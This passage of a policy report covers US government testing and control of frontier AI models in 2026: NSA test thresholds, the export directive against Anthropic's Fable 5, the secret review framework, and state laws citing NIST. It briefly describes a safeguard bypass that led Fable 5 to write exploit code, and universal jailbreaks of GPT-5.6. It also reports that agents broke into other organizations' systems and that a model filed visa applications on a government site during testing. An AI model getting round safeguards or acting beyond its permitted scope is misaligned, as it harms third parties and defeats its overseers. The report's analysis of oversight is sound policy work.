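| Designing the classified tests and setting the threshold | Treasury, NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Consulted |
| Deciding that a model is covered | The NSA director | Not named, even among those the director consults |
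| Designing the voluntary framework for early access | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Consulted |
| Choosing trusted partners | The government and the developer | Not specified |

The NSA is a logical choice because its staff know far more than NIST's about breaking into well-defended networks, and they can work with secrets that most of NIST's scientists cannot see. But the NSA also collects intelligence by exploiting flaws in foreign systems, so developers may wonder whether it will report every flaw a new model finds or keep some for its own use. The law firm Ropes & Gray expects foreign developers to be especially wary of giving their models to an American intelligence agency. It also notes that developers may not know in advance whether a model will cross a secret threshold, and that the public cannot comment on the criteria as it usually can on federal standards.

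The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it, and that no outside expert can catch a mistake. This slightly overstates the director's control, because Treasury and CISA help design the tests. The concern is still sound, because if the threshold is too high, a dangerous model may go unreviewed, and the people best placed to notice will be those who chose the threshold.

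The federation proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. These centers do not depend on money from AI developers, and they already have cleared staff and secure buildings. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The plan would add some time and cost. Its main weakness is that the centers work under Pentagon contracts, so they would be more independent of OpenAI than of the Pentagon, which includes the NSA. The federation would also have NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners, since the order sets none and writing criteria is ordinary work for a standards body.

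CAISI's public role shrank at the same time. In June, administration officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Gizmodo also describes a White House fight over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see. The order's last deadline was August 1, so carrying it out is a weaker reason to withhold the reports now than it was in June.

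### The June directive to Anthropic

On June 9, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5, with strong safeguards, went on general sale, and Mythos 5, with fewer, went to a small group of organizations for defensive security work. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals' access to both, including those inside the United States and those among its own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

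The directive used export control law, which lets the Commerce Department require a license before sensitive technology goes abroad. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export", which is why the directive covered Anthropic's own staff. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* quotes the justification, a concern over "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security, which matches the wording of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act exempts decisions made under it from the main federal statute on public notice and court review, so Commerce could act quickly and Anthropic had few ways to contest the decision.

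The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 in a way that bypassed its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. If so, the bypass gave an attacker almost nothing new. However, outsiders must rely mostly on Anthropic's account, and officials may have had another motive. 9to5Mac, citing Axios, reports that the administration had already tried and failed to stop Anthropic from releasing the model.

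Commerce let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and withdrew the controls on both models on June 30. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Commerce Secretary Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that a product will reach the wrong hands. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks and to cooperate with the government. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after about 19 days off the market.

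In the meantime, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It promised the government earlier access to important models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the testers, computing power for joint research, and prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks.

Anthropic also says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not seem to have published its assessment. If Anthropic's account is accurate, Commerce's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that had not satisfied the secretary.

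Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a clear and fair process based on technical facts.

### Approval of early users

OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 began two weeks after the directive. Fortune (2026) contrasted OpenAI, which had accepted a request, with Anthropic, which had obeyed an order. AP (2026) reported on June 26 that both companies were limiting their new models to customers the administration had approved, so the difference between a request and an order mattered less to customers.

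In July, CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter in reporting that this kind of approval had become regular practice. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the story. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen the members of their early-access programs for cybersecurity, Project Glasswing and Daybreak. According to the report, the government now had to approve the lists as part of an effort called Gold Eagle. The White House said participation was voluntary, and it had already denied approving the release of GPT-5.6.

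These accounts are compatible in a narrow sense, because a company could remain free to choose its public launch date while officials decided who got the model before then. The order provides for the government to help select trusted partners. But Mythos 5 was not on general sale, so approving its partners amounted to approving its release.

### The August framework

On August 3, a White House official said that the voluntary framework "was complete by the deadline" (Axios, 2026, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*). Officials discussed it the next day with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Fortune (2026) adds Google to the list and reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. They were in a poor position to refuse. OpenAI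 and Anthropic had just disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*).

Most public information about the framework comes from unnamed people who attended briefings. They told Axios that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. The government would keep the models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them, and log every access. Officials from several agencies would take part in the review, so CAISI may still do some of the testing. The White House reportedly encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which makes the results more relevant to the product but leaves less time to fix problems.

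In July, before the framework existed, the Congressional Research Service said a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short. The companies' agreement in August eased the first concern, at least for those invited, but the other two remain. The order's tests measure hacking ability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing pathogens could fall below the threshold. The phrase "national security risks" in the August framework may be broad enough to cover such a model, but outsiders cannot be sure.

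Excluding open models leaves a larger gap. Testing before release is more valuable for an open model than for a closed one, because nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded them. A developer with a dangerous closed model could also avoid the review by releasing the weights, although few companies would give away their best product for that reason. The administration presumably wanted to avoid burdening American open models while they compete with Chinese ones.

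The White House still does not seem to have published the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported on August 4 that only participating companies would see the details. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking for its publication. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act and received 132 pages, nearly all blacked out. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

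The government has good reason to hide the test questions and perhaps the exact threshold, since a developer that knew them could train a model to score just below the threshold. Keeping the other terms secret, such as what happens when testers find something serious, mainly disadvantages smaller developers, which cannot prepare for a review because only their larger competitors have read the rules. It also leaves foreign governments uncertain about the terms. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and asks whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other countries. The White House's request to withhold models from AISI had already raised this issue.

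### Incident reports that are "not optional"

At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities after meeting the president. They promised internal controls on their models, independent audits, and a board-level committee to review progress. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the commitments "morally binding" and that the White House announced no means of enforcing them.

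The administration took a harsher tone on October 9, just after Anthropic told the government that one of its models had filed 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website during testing. The department processed none of them and said nobody had hacked its systems. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House group set up by President Trump, responded that all AI companies must report such incidents immediately and repair any harm. Its leaders told Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*) that "this notification and remediation process is not optional."

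The group's statement mentions no statute or penalty, and a White House task force cannot create a legal duty for private companies by announcing one. The statement does mention a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, which is probably the September commitment. If so, the administration was treating a legally unenforceable promise as an obligation.

Companies still have practical reasons to obey. The group's co-chairs include the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies for deceiving consumers, and a senior Pentagon official whose department buys AI. Curi and colleagues do not name anyone from NIST among the group's leaders.

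### Why a voluntary request is hard to refuse

A company that receives a request from the White House has to consider what else the government might do to it. Before June, Anthropic had argued with the Pentagon over the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labeled the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic sued. By May the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the label and use Anthropic's new models, so the government could also reward the company by restoring its access to federal customers.

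RUSI argues that a company under such a label has little leverage to refuse voluntary access. It says companies also have a commercial reason to agree, because close ties to national security agencies can bring contracts. Developers negotiate these terms separately, with no common standard to appeal to, so the government can press harder on some than on others.

A rough calculation shows why the threat can work even if the government rarely carries it out. Suppose that a review would delay a launch by 10 days, and that a developer thinks refusing would raise the chance of a suspension from 5% to 25%. If a suspension lasted 19 days, as Fable 5's did, refusing would add

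(0.25 − 0.05) × 19 = 3.8

expected days off the market, so the developer would do better to refuse. If it feared a suspension of 90 days, refusing would add 18 expected days, and it would do better to cooperate. These numbers are arbitrary, and a day without an existing product probably costs more than a day's delay to a new one. But Anthropic could not have known on June 12 that its suspension would end within the month. Much of the pressure comes from that uncertainty.

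The threat encourages companies to cooperate only if cooperating makes them safer from it. Anthropic had let the US government and AISI test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and Commerce suspended the model anyway. Other developers could conclude that voluntary testing doesn't protect them. If the administration really had asked Anthropic not to release the model, they could also conclude that they should do as the White House asks. OpenAI accepted a limited preview two weeks later, which fits the second conclusion better.

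### Whether the pressure helps NIST

One reading of these events is that White House pressure secures the compliance NIST cannot demand, and some evidence supports it. Anthropic offered the government more access and more help after the directive, and it names CAISI among the bodies it works with. OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 from most customers while CAISI ran further tests. Meta, which had no agreement with CAISI in June, attended the August meeting and signed the September commitment.

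However, these companies were responding to senior officials, whose concerns did not closely follow the test results. Anthropic had to strengthen safeguards that CAISI reportedly already admired, because of a bypass that Anthropic considered minor. The US government let OpenAI launch GPT-5.6 widely even though AISI had found universal jailbreaks for it. The cases are not equivalent, because AISI had inside help, but if officials had been acting on test findings, they would probably have been at least as worried about GPT-5.6 as about Fable 5.

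The opposing reading is that the pressure damages the trust that CAISI's access depends on. NIST and the export control bureau both belong to the Commerce Department, under Lutnick. A developer that shows CAISI a weakness is therefore showing it to a department that can take the product off the market, which makes CAISI's own lack of enforcement powers much less reassuring.

This damage is mostly a prediction so far. Amazon's researchers, not CAISI, wrote the report behind the June directive, and no public case shows a voluntary CAISI test leading to an export restriction. Also, no developer is known to have reduced CAISI's access because of the directive. Engineers would probably volunteer less information first, and outsiders cannot observe that. White House pressure may well lead developers to give CAISI more models but admit fewer problems with them.

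Commerce could reduce this risk by promising not to base export restrictions on a weakness that a developer had reported voluntarily and was fixing, except when the danger was grave and immediate. The FAA makes a similar promise to pilots who report to NASA. Commerce does not appear to have made one to AI developers.

NIST could also help with the technical disagreement behind the June directive. Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says Amazon's technique would score very low on the first measure. But developers have an interest in a scale that makes their failures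 look small, so NIST would be a more credible author. A NIST scale would protect developers from another sudden suspension only if Commerce agreed to apply it before restricting a model.

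## How regulators and lawmakers rely on a standards body's work

NIST cannot make a company follow its guidance, but a legislature can write a NIST document into a law, an agency can put it in a contract, and a judge can treat it as a description of what a careful company does. None of this gives NIST new powers or requires its agreement.

Regulators can also rely on a tester's findings about a particular model. This is much harder than citing a published guideline, because a finding about an unreleased model exists only if the developer let somebody test it. American lawmakers have used NIST's guidance in many places but have hardly used CAISI's test results.

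### Four routes from guidance to obligation

Lawmakers and regulators rely on a standard most directly when they require people to follow it. Federal agencies often write such requirements into their rules because the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 directs them to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies instead of inventing their own. An agency may decline to use a consensus standard that would be unlawful or impractical, but it must explain why to the White House budget office.

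The preference for consensus standards does not directly favor NIST, which usually consults the public and then decides for itself what to publish. An agency writing rules on AI risk would therefore have to consider ISO/IEC 42001, an international consensus standard for managing AI systems, before turning to a NIST guideline. Few consensus standards exist for testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, so an agency would have more freedom to use NIST's work for that purpose.

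NIST's security standards bind federal agencies more tightly. Federal law lets the secretary of commerce make them compulsory for civilian agencies' computer systems. One of them, FIPS 200, sets minimum requirements in 17 areas, such as access control and incident response. It requires agencies to meet these minimums with safeguards from a much longer NIST catalog, Special Publication 800-53. The catalog is guidance, but agencies must use it because a compulsory standard refers to it. These rules do not apply to national security systems or bind AI developers.

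Government contracts can extend such rules to private companies. The Pentagon requires contractors that hold certain sensitive information to follow another NIST document, Special Publication 800-171, and a contractor that misreports its compliance can face a fraud case. In 2025 MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defense contractor, paid $4.6 million to settle one. It had reported a score of 104 on a scale from −203 to 110, and it left that score in place for almost a year after a consultant told it the correct figure was −142. NIST wrote the requirements, but the Pentagon made them a condition of the contract and the Justice Department enforced them.

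The government may do something similar with AI. Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* describes a contract clause that the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, proposed in March 2026. The draft covers contractors that sell AI to the government and contractors that only use AI in their government work. If GSA put a NIST test method into a clause that broad, a developer that refused the test would lose many federal customers.

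Lawmakers can reward companies for following guidance by giving them a legal defense. Since 2018, Ohio has let a business that suffers a data breach defend itself against some lawsuits by showing that its security program reasonably conformed to a recognized framework, such as NIST's. The law doesn't require businesses to follow any of these frameworks.

Courts may also consider guidance that no statute mentions. In a negligence case, the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and either side can offer a NIST document as evidence of what that involves. Such evidence is rarely conclusive. In the 1932 *T.J. Hooper* case, a federal appeals court held a tugboat company responsible for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios either, but Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry can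 be too slow to adopt a precaution. An AI developer could likewise follow all of NIST's guidance and still lose a case if it had neglected some cheap and obvious safeguard. How much weight courts will give NIST's AI guidance seems largely untested.

### The AI Risk Management Framework in Colorado and Texas

In January 2023 NIST published the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, as Congress had required. It gives general advice to any organization that builds or uses AI, arranged around four activities that NIST calls govern, map, measure and manage. In July 2024 NIST added a companion document, the Generative AI Profile, which covers 12 risks of systems that produce text, images and other material. The risks include help with weapons, harmful bias and false information.

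Colorado was the first state to build the framework into a broad AI law. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) dealt with discrimination by "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. A company accused of a violation could defend itself by proving two things:

- It had found and fixed the violation through feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review.
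- It otherwise complied with the latest version of NIST's framework and with ISO/IEC 42001, with an equivalent framework, or with one that the attorney general had designated.

Following NIST's framework was therefore never enough by itself.

Nobody used this defense, because the act never took effect. The legislature first postponed it from February to June 2026. xAI then sued to overturn it, and the Justice Department intervened, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that takes effect on January 1, 2027 (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026).

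The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), does not mention NIST. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) notes that the bill removes the duties to use reasonable care against discrimination and to maintain a risk-management program. The legislature listed specific tasks instead. For example, a developer must tell its business customers about a system's intended uses and known limitations, and a business that uses the system to turn down a job applicant must explain the system's role within 30 days. These duties are narrower than the old ones, but a company can more easily check whether it has met them than whether it has followed a framework of general advice.

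Texas's *H.B. No. 149*, in force since January 1, 2026, prohibits, among other things, developing or deploying AI with the intent to encourage suicide or crime or to discriminate unlawfully. A company escapes liability if it discovers a violation through an internal review while substantially complying with the latest version of the Generative AI Profile or another recognized framework. Otherwise, a court can impose penalties of up to $12,000 for a curable violation, $200,000 for an incurable one, and $40,000 a day for a continuing one.

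NIST's role in this defense is limited. A company that discovers the violation through its own testing or someone else's feedback escapes liability without following any framework. Companies also get 60 days to cure a violation after the attorney general notifies them, and the law presumes that they used reasonable care unless the state shows otherwise. The main prohibitions cover only deliberate misconduct, and a company that sets out to break the law is unlikely to follow NIST's advice and discover its own violation, although reviewers in a large company might catch a rogue team.

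### How California and New York refer to standards

Colorado and Texas wrote their laws for AI systems in general. California and New York wrote theirs for frontier developers, and neither names NIST.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Standards mentioned | Effect of not following them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 | Replaced before it took effect | Latest NIST framework with ISO/IEC 42001, or an alternative | The company would have lost a defense |
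| Colorado, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | None | None |
| Texas | In force | Latest NIST Generative AI Profile, or an alternative | The company loses one of several defenses |
| California | In force | National and international standards in general | None, unless the company promised to follow them |
| New York | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | National and international standards in general | None, unless the company promised to follow them |

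The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework describing how it "approaches" the use of national standards, international standards and industry best practices. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the state's RAISE Act, requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same subjects. New York's wording leaves less room for generalities, but a developer could probably satisfy either law by explaining why it chose not to follow a particular NIST guideline.

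Both laws also require a developer to comply with its own framework. If Anthropic promised in its framework to test every new model with a certain NIST method, skipping the test would break the law. A voluntary guideline can therefore become binding on a company that promises to follow it, but not on competitors that make no such promise.

This arrangement gives developers another reason to keep their promises vague, although the fines are small for such companies. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face the fine. New York's limit is the same for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

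In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group ARI objects to this weakness. It wants federal agencies to be able to start formal standard-setting and hold companies to the results, which could include minimum safety measures. New York has moved slightly in this direction. Its RAISE Act gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office might use that authority to specify which standards a framework has to address, though requiring developers to follow a standard would probably go beyond the act's wording.

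Federal guidance can have a stronger effect on incident reporting. Both states may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as their own. A developer may then declare that it will follow the designated document instead of the state's rules. After that, failing to meet the document's standards violates state law, even if the document is voluntary at the federal level.

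If NIST published guidance asking developers to report serious incidents within 10 days, California could designate it because the state normally allows 15 days, but New York could not because it allows only 72 hours. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that New York, unlike California, also requires developers to send it copies of their federal reports.

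### Whether anyone receives CAISI's test results

In March 2026 CAISI signed a memorandum of understanding with GSA, which might have given purchasing officials a way to see its test results. The memorandum supports USAi, a platform where federal agencies can try out and adopt AI systems. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) promises guidelines for assessing systems before agencies deploy them and tools for measuring how well they work afterward. GSA says CAISI will also help it choose and interpret benchmarks and test models on real federal work.

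Neither agency's announcement mentions CAISI sharing its test results. The memorandum appears to help GSA run its own evaluations, which it can do as a customer without special access to unreleased models. GSA could use these evaluations to check whether a chatbot summarizes documents accurately, but not to learn whether the same model, with its safeguards removed, had helped CAISI's testers plan an attack.

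No regulator or purchasing agency is publicly known to receive CAISI's results routinely. Evaluators from other agencies who take part in the tests see some of the results, but may not be free to use them to enforce a law or choose a supplier.

The closest known case of regulators relying on a standards body's work is the Commerce Department's suspension of Anthropic's models in June, when export officials presumably learned what CAISI had concluded about the safeguards. But this was a single decision within one department, and no published rule required CAISI to share its conclusions or the officials to follow them.

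State regulators have to rely mostly on developers for information about CAISI's testing. In California and New York, large frontier developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. These disclosures may reveal that CAISI tested a model, but the developer writes the summary and may redact parts of it to protect trade secrets or national security. Both states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but an attorney general would need to see CAISI's findings to prove that a developer had misrepresented them.

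A regulator might get CAISI's test results from the developer instead. In Texas, a consumer complaint allows the attorney general to demand a company's performance metrics, a list of known limitations and other documents needed for the investigation, which could include an unclassified CAISI report. But a developer that expected this might ask CAISI to report bad results by phone, or avoid the test. None of these four states' laws protects a developer that volunteers for a CAISI test the way the FAA protects pilots who report to NASA.

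### What regulators gain from shared guidance

Using a standards body's guidance saves a small regulator from having to become an expert in AI. Colorado's legislature gave its law department $46,190 for the new act's first budget year, assuming the work needed 0.4 of a full-time employee. That could not pay for a serious testing program, or even to write a good technical standard. NIST can do this work once, and every state can use the results.

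Shared guidance also helps regulators and companies use terms the same way. Colorado's 2024 act relied on NIST to define "red teaming", which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Without a common definition, a company might count an afternoon of trick questions as red teaming while the attorney general expected weeks of expert work. Similarly, California's and New York's laws share much of the same text, so a developer can probably write one safety framework for both.

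These benefits depend on whether the guidance covers what the regulator needs to decide. NIST's framework helps companies organize their work on risk, but by design, each organization decides how much risk to accept. The framework therefore has no threshold that a regulator could use to judge whether GPT-5.6's safeguards were strong enough for release. The NSA's threshold for covered frontier models is more specific, but it is secret, and state lawmakers cannot sensibly write a test into law that neither they nor most companies are allowed to read.

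### Losing access to evidence

A regulator that relies on another body's test results can lose its evidence even if its own powers don't change. A British regulator that depended on AISI would have had no test results for Mythos 5.1 when the model launched in September. CAISI's decision to stop publishing its reports has a similar effect on American states, even though CAISI still has access.

A regulator can keep using a NIST guidance document from 2024 even after every developer has stopped cooperating with CAISI. But the document will go out of date, and testers who no longer see the newest models will find it harder to write a good replacement. Relying on guidance therefore doesn't require access to any particular model, but keeping it current over several years requires access to some of the best ones.

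A regulator can reduce the danger of relying on an outside tester by keeping a few technical staff and having a legal right to the developer's records. It would then have some evidence if the tester lost access, and it could judge whether the tester's findings were sound. The fees New York plans to charge large frontier developers to fund its new office could pay for such staff. Some regulators outside the United States, including the EU's, already have stronger rights to information.

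### Lobbying over a text that has become binding

Companies have less reason to fight over advice they can ignore. If a law makes following the same advice a legal defense or a condition of sale, each sentence can affect what they spend on compliance and whether they win in court. A developer might then lobby NIST to replace "test every major update" with "consider testing major updates", which would remove most of the obligation.

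NIST needs the companies' technical knowledge, so it cannot shut them out. It can publish drafts and comments so that outsiders see who asked for a change, but smaller companies and public interest groups will still have fewer people to send to the meetings. NIST may also soften a document without any lobbying if its staff worry about turning good practice into a legal minimum. It can more easily recommend an ambitious test in a guideline if nobody will be fined for not running it.

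This danger is mostly a prediction for frontier AI, because no law yet gives NIST's guidance enough force to be worth a major fight. Colorado's experience suggests that companies may challenge the law rather than the guidance. xAI challenged the state's 2024 act in court, and the legislature removed the reference to NIST's framework along with most of the duties the framework supported.

### Political revision of the framework

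In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told NIST to revise the AI Risk Management Framework to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. It is unclear how much of this NIST has done. The instruction matters because state lawmakers had already begun to use the framework, and because the reasons for the change were political rather than technical.

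Colorado's 2024 act would have been especially exposed to federal changes in the framework, because it dealt with discrimination and its defense depended on the "latest version." If the act had taken effect, federal officials could have changed what counted as good conduct under a Colorado civil rights law without a vote in Colorado. The effect would have been limited, because a company claiming the defense would also have had to comply with ISO/IEC 42001 and to have found and fixed the violation.

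Texas is in a different position because its law cites the Generative AI Profile, while the Action Plan named only the main framework. Changing the framework alone would not affect the Texas defense. But the profile discusses false information and harmful bias at some length, so officials who wanted a thorough revision would probably change it too. The Texas defense would then immediately depend on the new text.

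Supporters of the instruction can argue that elected officials are entitled to set an agency's priorities. They also have a fair point about these particular edits, since the framework's advice on workforce diversity is not measurement science and deleting it would hardly affect a test for cyberattacks or biological weapons. But a later administration could use the same power to delete advice on dangerous capabilities, or to restore everything its predecessor had removed. Companies would then have to revise their compliance programs after an election even if the technology had not changed.

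Lawmakers can protect themselves from later changes to a standard by citing a fixed edition, as federal agencies generally must when they incorporate an outside standard into a regulation. A later edition then has no effect until the agency amends its rule. But a fixed edition goes out of date, and in AI this happens quickly. As a compromise, Ohio's cybersecurity law gives businesses a year to adapt to a new version of a framework, but they still have to accept whatever it contains.

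California's and New York's incident reporting rules include a better safeguard. A state office must decide that a federal document is strict enough before developers can rely on it, and withdraw its approval if the document no longer qualifies. NIST could improve such a document without waiting for a new state law, but a federal official could not weaken the state's requirements by editing it. The office would need staff who can recognize when a technical change weakens the document.

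## Bodies that already have a legal right of access

A legislature can give a public body a right to evidence without letting it decide what companies do next. American transport safety has worked this way for decades. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, a different body from CAISI) started mostly as a voluntary partner and has gradually gained compulsory powers. The European Union's AI Office can both examine AI models and fine their developers.

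| Body | What it can demand | What it can do about a danger it finds |
|---|---|---|
| National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) | Records, testimony and equipment connected with an accident | Recommend changes |
| CISA | The names of the owners of vulnerable systems; reports of serious cyberattacks, once it finishes a rule | Warn and advise companies |
| EU AI Office | Documents about a general-purpose AI model, and access to the model | Require repairs, restrict or recall the model, and fine the developer |

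### The National Transportation Safety Board

The NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and major accidents on railroads, highways, waterways and pipelines. Its *Annual Report to Congress 2025* describes the NTSB as an independent agency that determines the probable cause of each accident and recommends ways to prevent another. The agency is outside the Department of Transportation, so it can criticize the FAA, which is part of that department.

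Federal law lets the NTSB inspect and test equipment, copy records, and subpoena witnesses and documents. The board can ask a federal court to enforce a subpoena, but it cannot ground an aircraft or order a manufacturer to redesign one. NIST itself has subpoena power when it investigates building failures, under a 2002 law that Congress passed after the World Trade Center collapsed.

The NTSB has about 400 staff and cannot employ experts on every aircraft and engine, so it invites organizations with useful knowledge to join an investigation as "parties". After an airline crash, these usually include the airline, the manufacturers and the pilots' union, while the FAA is entitled to take part. The parties' engineers work in groups under an NTSB investigator and help establish the facts. The parties may propose conclusions, but NTSB staff analyze the evidence without them, and the board's members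 vote on the probable cause.

A party to an NTSB investigation may not send lawyers or insurers to represent it, or release information about the investigation without permission. In April 2018, the NTSB removed Tesla from its investigation of a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, because the company had published details of the crash. Tesla said it had already decided to leave. The NTSB could still demand Tesla's records, a power that CAISI and AISI do not have over AI developers.

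One weakness of the party system is that a manufacturer that expects victims to sue it has a reason to steer attention toward the pilot. Congress has reduced this incentive by barring the board's final reports from lawsuits for damages, though courts can admit investigators' factual reports.

Companies and regulators adopt most of the board's recommendations, but the exact rate depends on what one counts. NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* reports that the board issued 131 in 2025. During that year it closed 67 because the recipient had responded acceptably and 9 because the recipient had not, so the acceptable share was

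67 ÷ (67 + 9) ≈ 88%.

Many of these 76 recommendations probably date from earlier years. The figure also excludes recommendations that are still open, so a recipient can delay acting for a decade without lowering it.

Other counts are less favorable. *Up in the Air*, a journalistic investigation by the Arnolt Center, examined 25 years of recommendations to the FAA. The NTSB had marked nearly a quarter of them as closed after unacceptable action or as superseded by a new recommendation after a later crash. The railroad regulator had acted on only five of 81 recommendations, according to *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026).

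Even a well-known disaster does not guarantee quick action. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB finished its investigation a year later and made 50 recommendations. Six months after that, it complained that the country was "no closer today" to dealing with many of the safety gaps. One recommendation was to require equipment that shows pilots the positions of nearby aircraft. In simulations, this equipment could have alerted the pilots 59 seconds before the collision. The NTSB could not impose the requirement itself, and AVweb's *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* describes it urging lawmakers to reconcile two competing bills.

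The board can at least make some refusals public. The secretary of transportation must answer each recommendation within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute, the board's annual report to Congress must list the recommendations to the secretary or the Coast Guard that it closed as unacceptable. Private companies have no similar duty to reply. In 2017 the NTSB asked six carmakers to stop drivers from using automated driving features in conditions they were not designed for. Five responded, but Tesla had not by the time the board concluded the Mountain View investigation in February 2020.

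The NTSB shows that a body can compel evidence from companies and work closely with their engineers without regulating them. It is much weaker evidence about testing before release. The NTSB arrives after an accident, when the public wants an explanation and the company has no launch date to protect. CAISI would be looking for harm that might never occur, and its testing would take time the developer would rather spend selling the product. The 88% figure is also a poor guide to how AI developers would respond, because the FAA can turn a recommendation to an airline into an order, and American AI developers have no equivalent regulator.

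The comparison with the NTSB fits AI incidents better. In the summer of 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' systems during testing. A body with the NTSB's powers could have demanded the logs and questioned the engineers, instead of relying on what the companies chose to disclose.

### CISA's move from voluntary to compulsory powers

Congress created CISA within the Department of Homeland Security in 2018 to help protect government networks and critical infrastructure. CISA ran a compulsory security program for chemical plants until 2023, but its work with most companies was voluntary and consisted of offering warnings, free security scans and information about attacks.

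In January 2021, Congress gave CISA a narrow subpoena power. CISA's staff could find a vulnerable industrial control system on the internet but often saw only its IP address, so they didn't know whom to warn. CISA can now make an internet provider identify the customer, but it still cannot inspect the system or force the owner to fix it.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of March 2022 goes much further. Once CISA writes the detailed rule, companies it covers will have to report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. If a company appears to have hidden an attack, CISA can ask it for information, then issue a subpoena, then refer the matter to the Justice Department, which can sue. The law does not let CISA fine anyone, although Jen Easterly, then the agency's director, had told senators in September 2021 that subpoenas would be too slow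 and that she favored fines.

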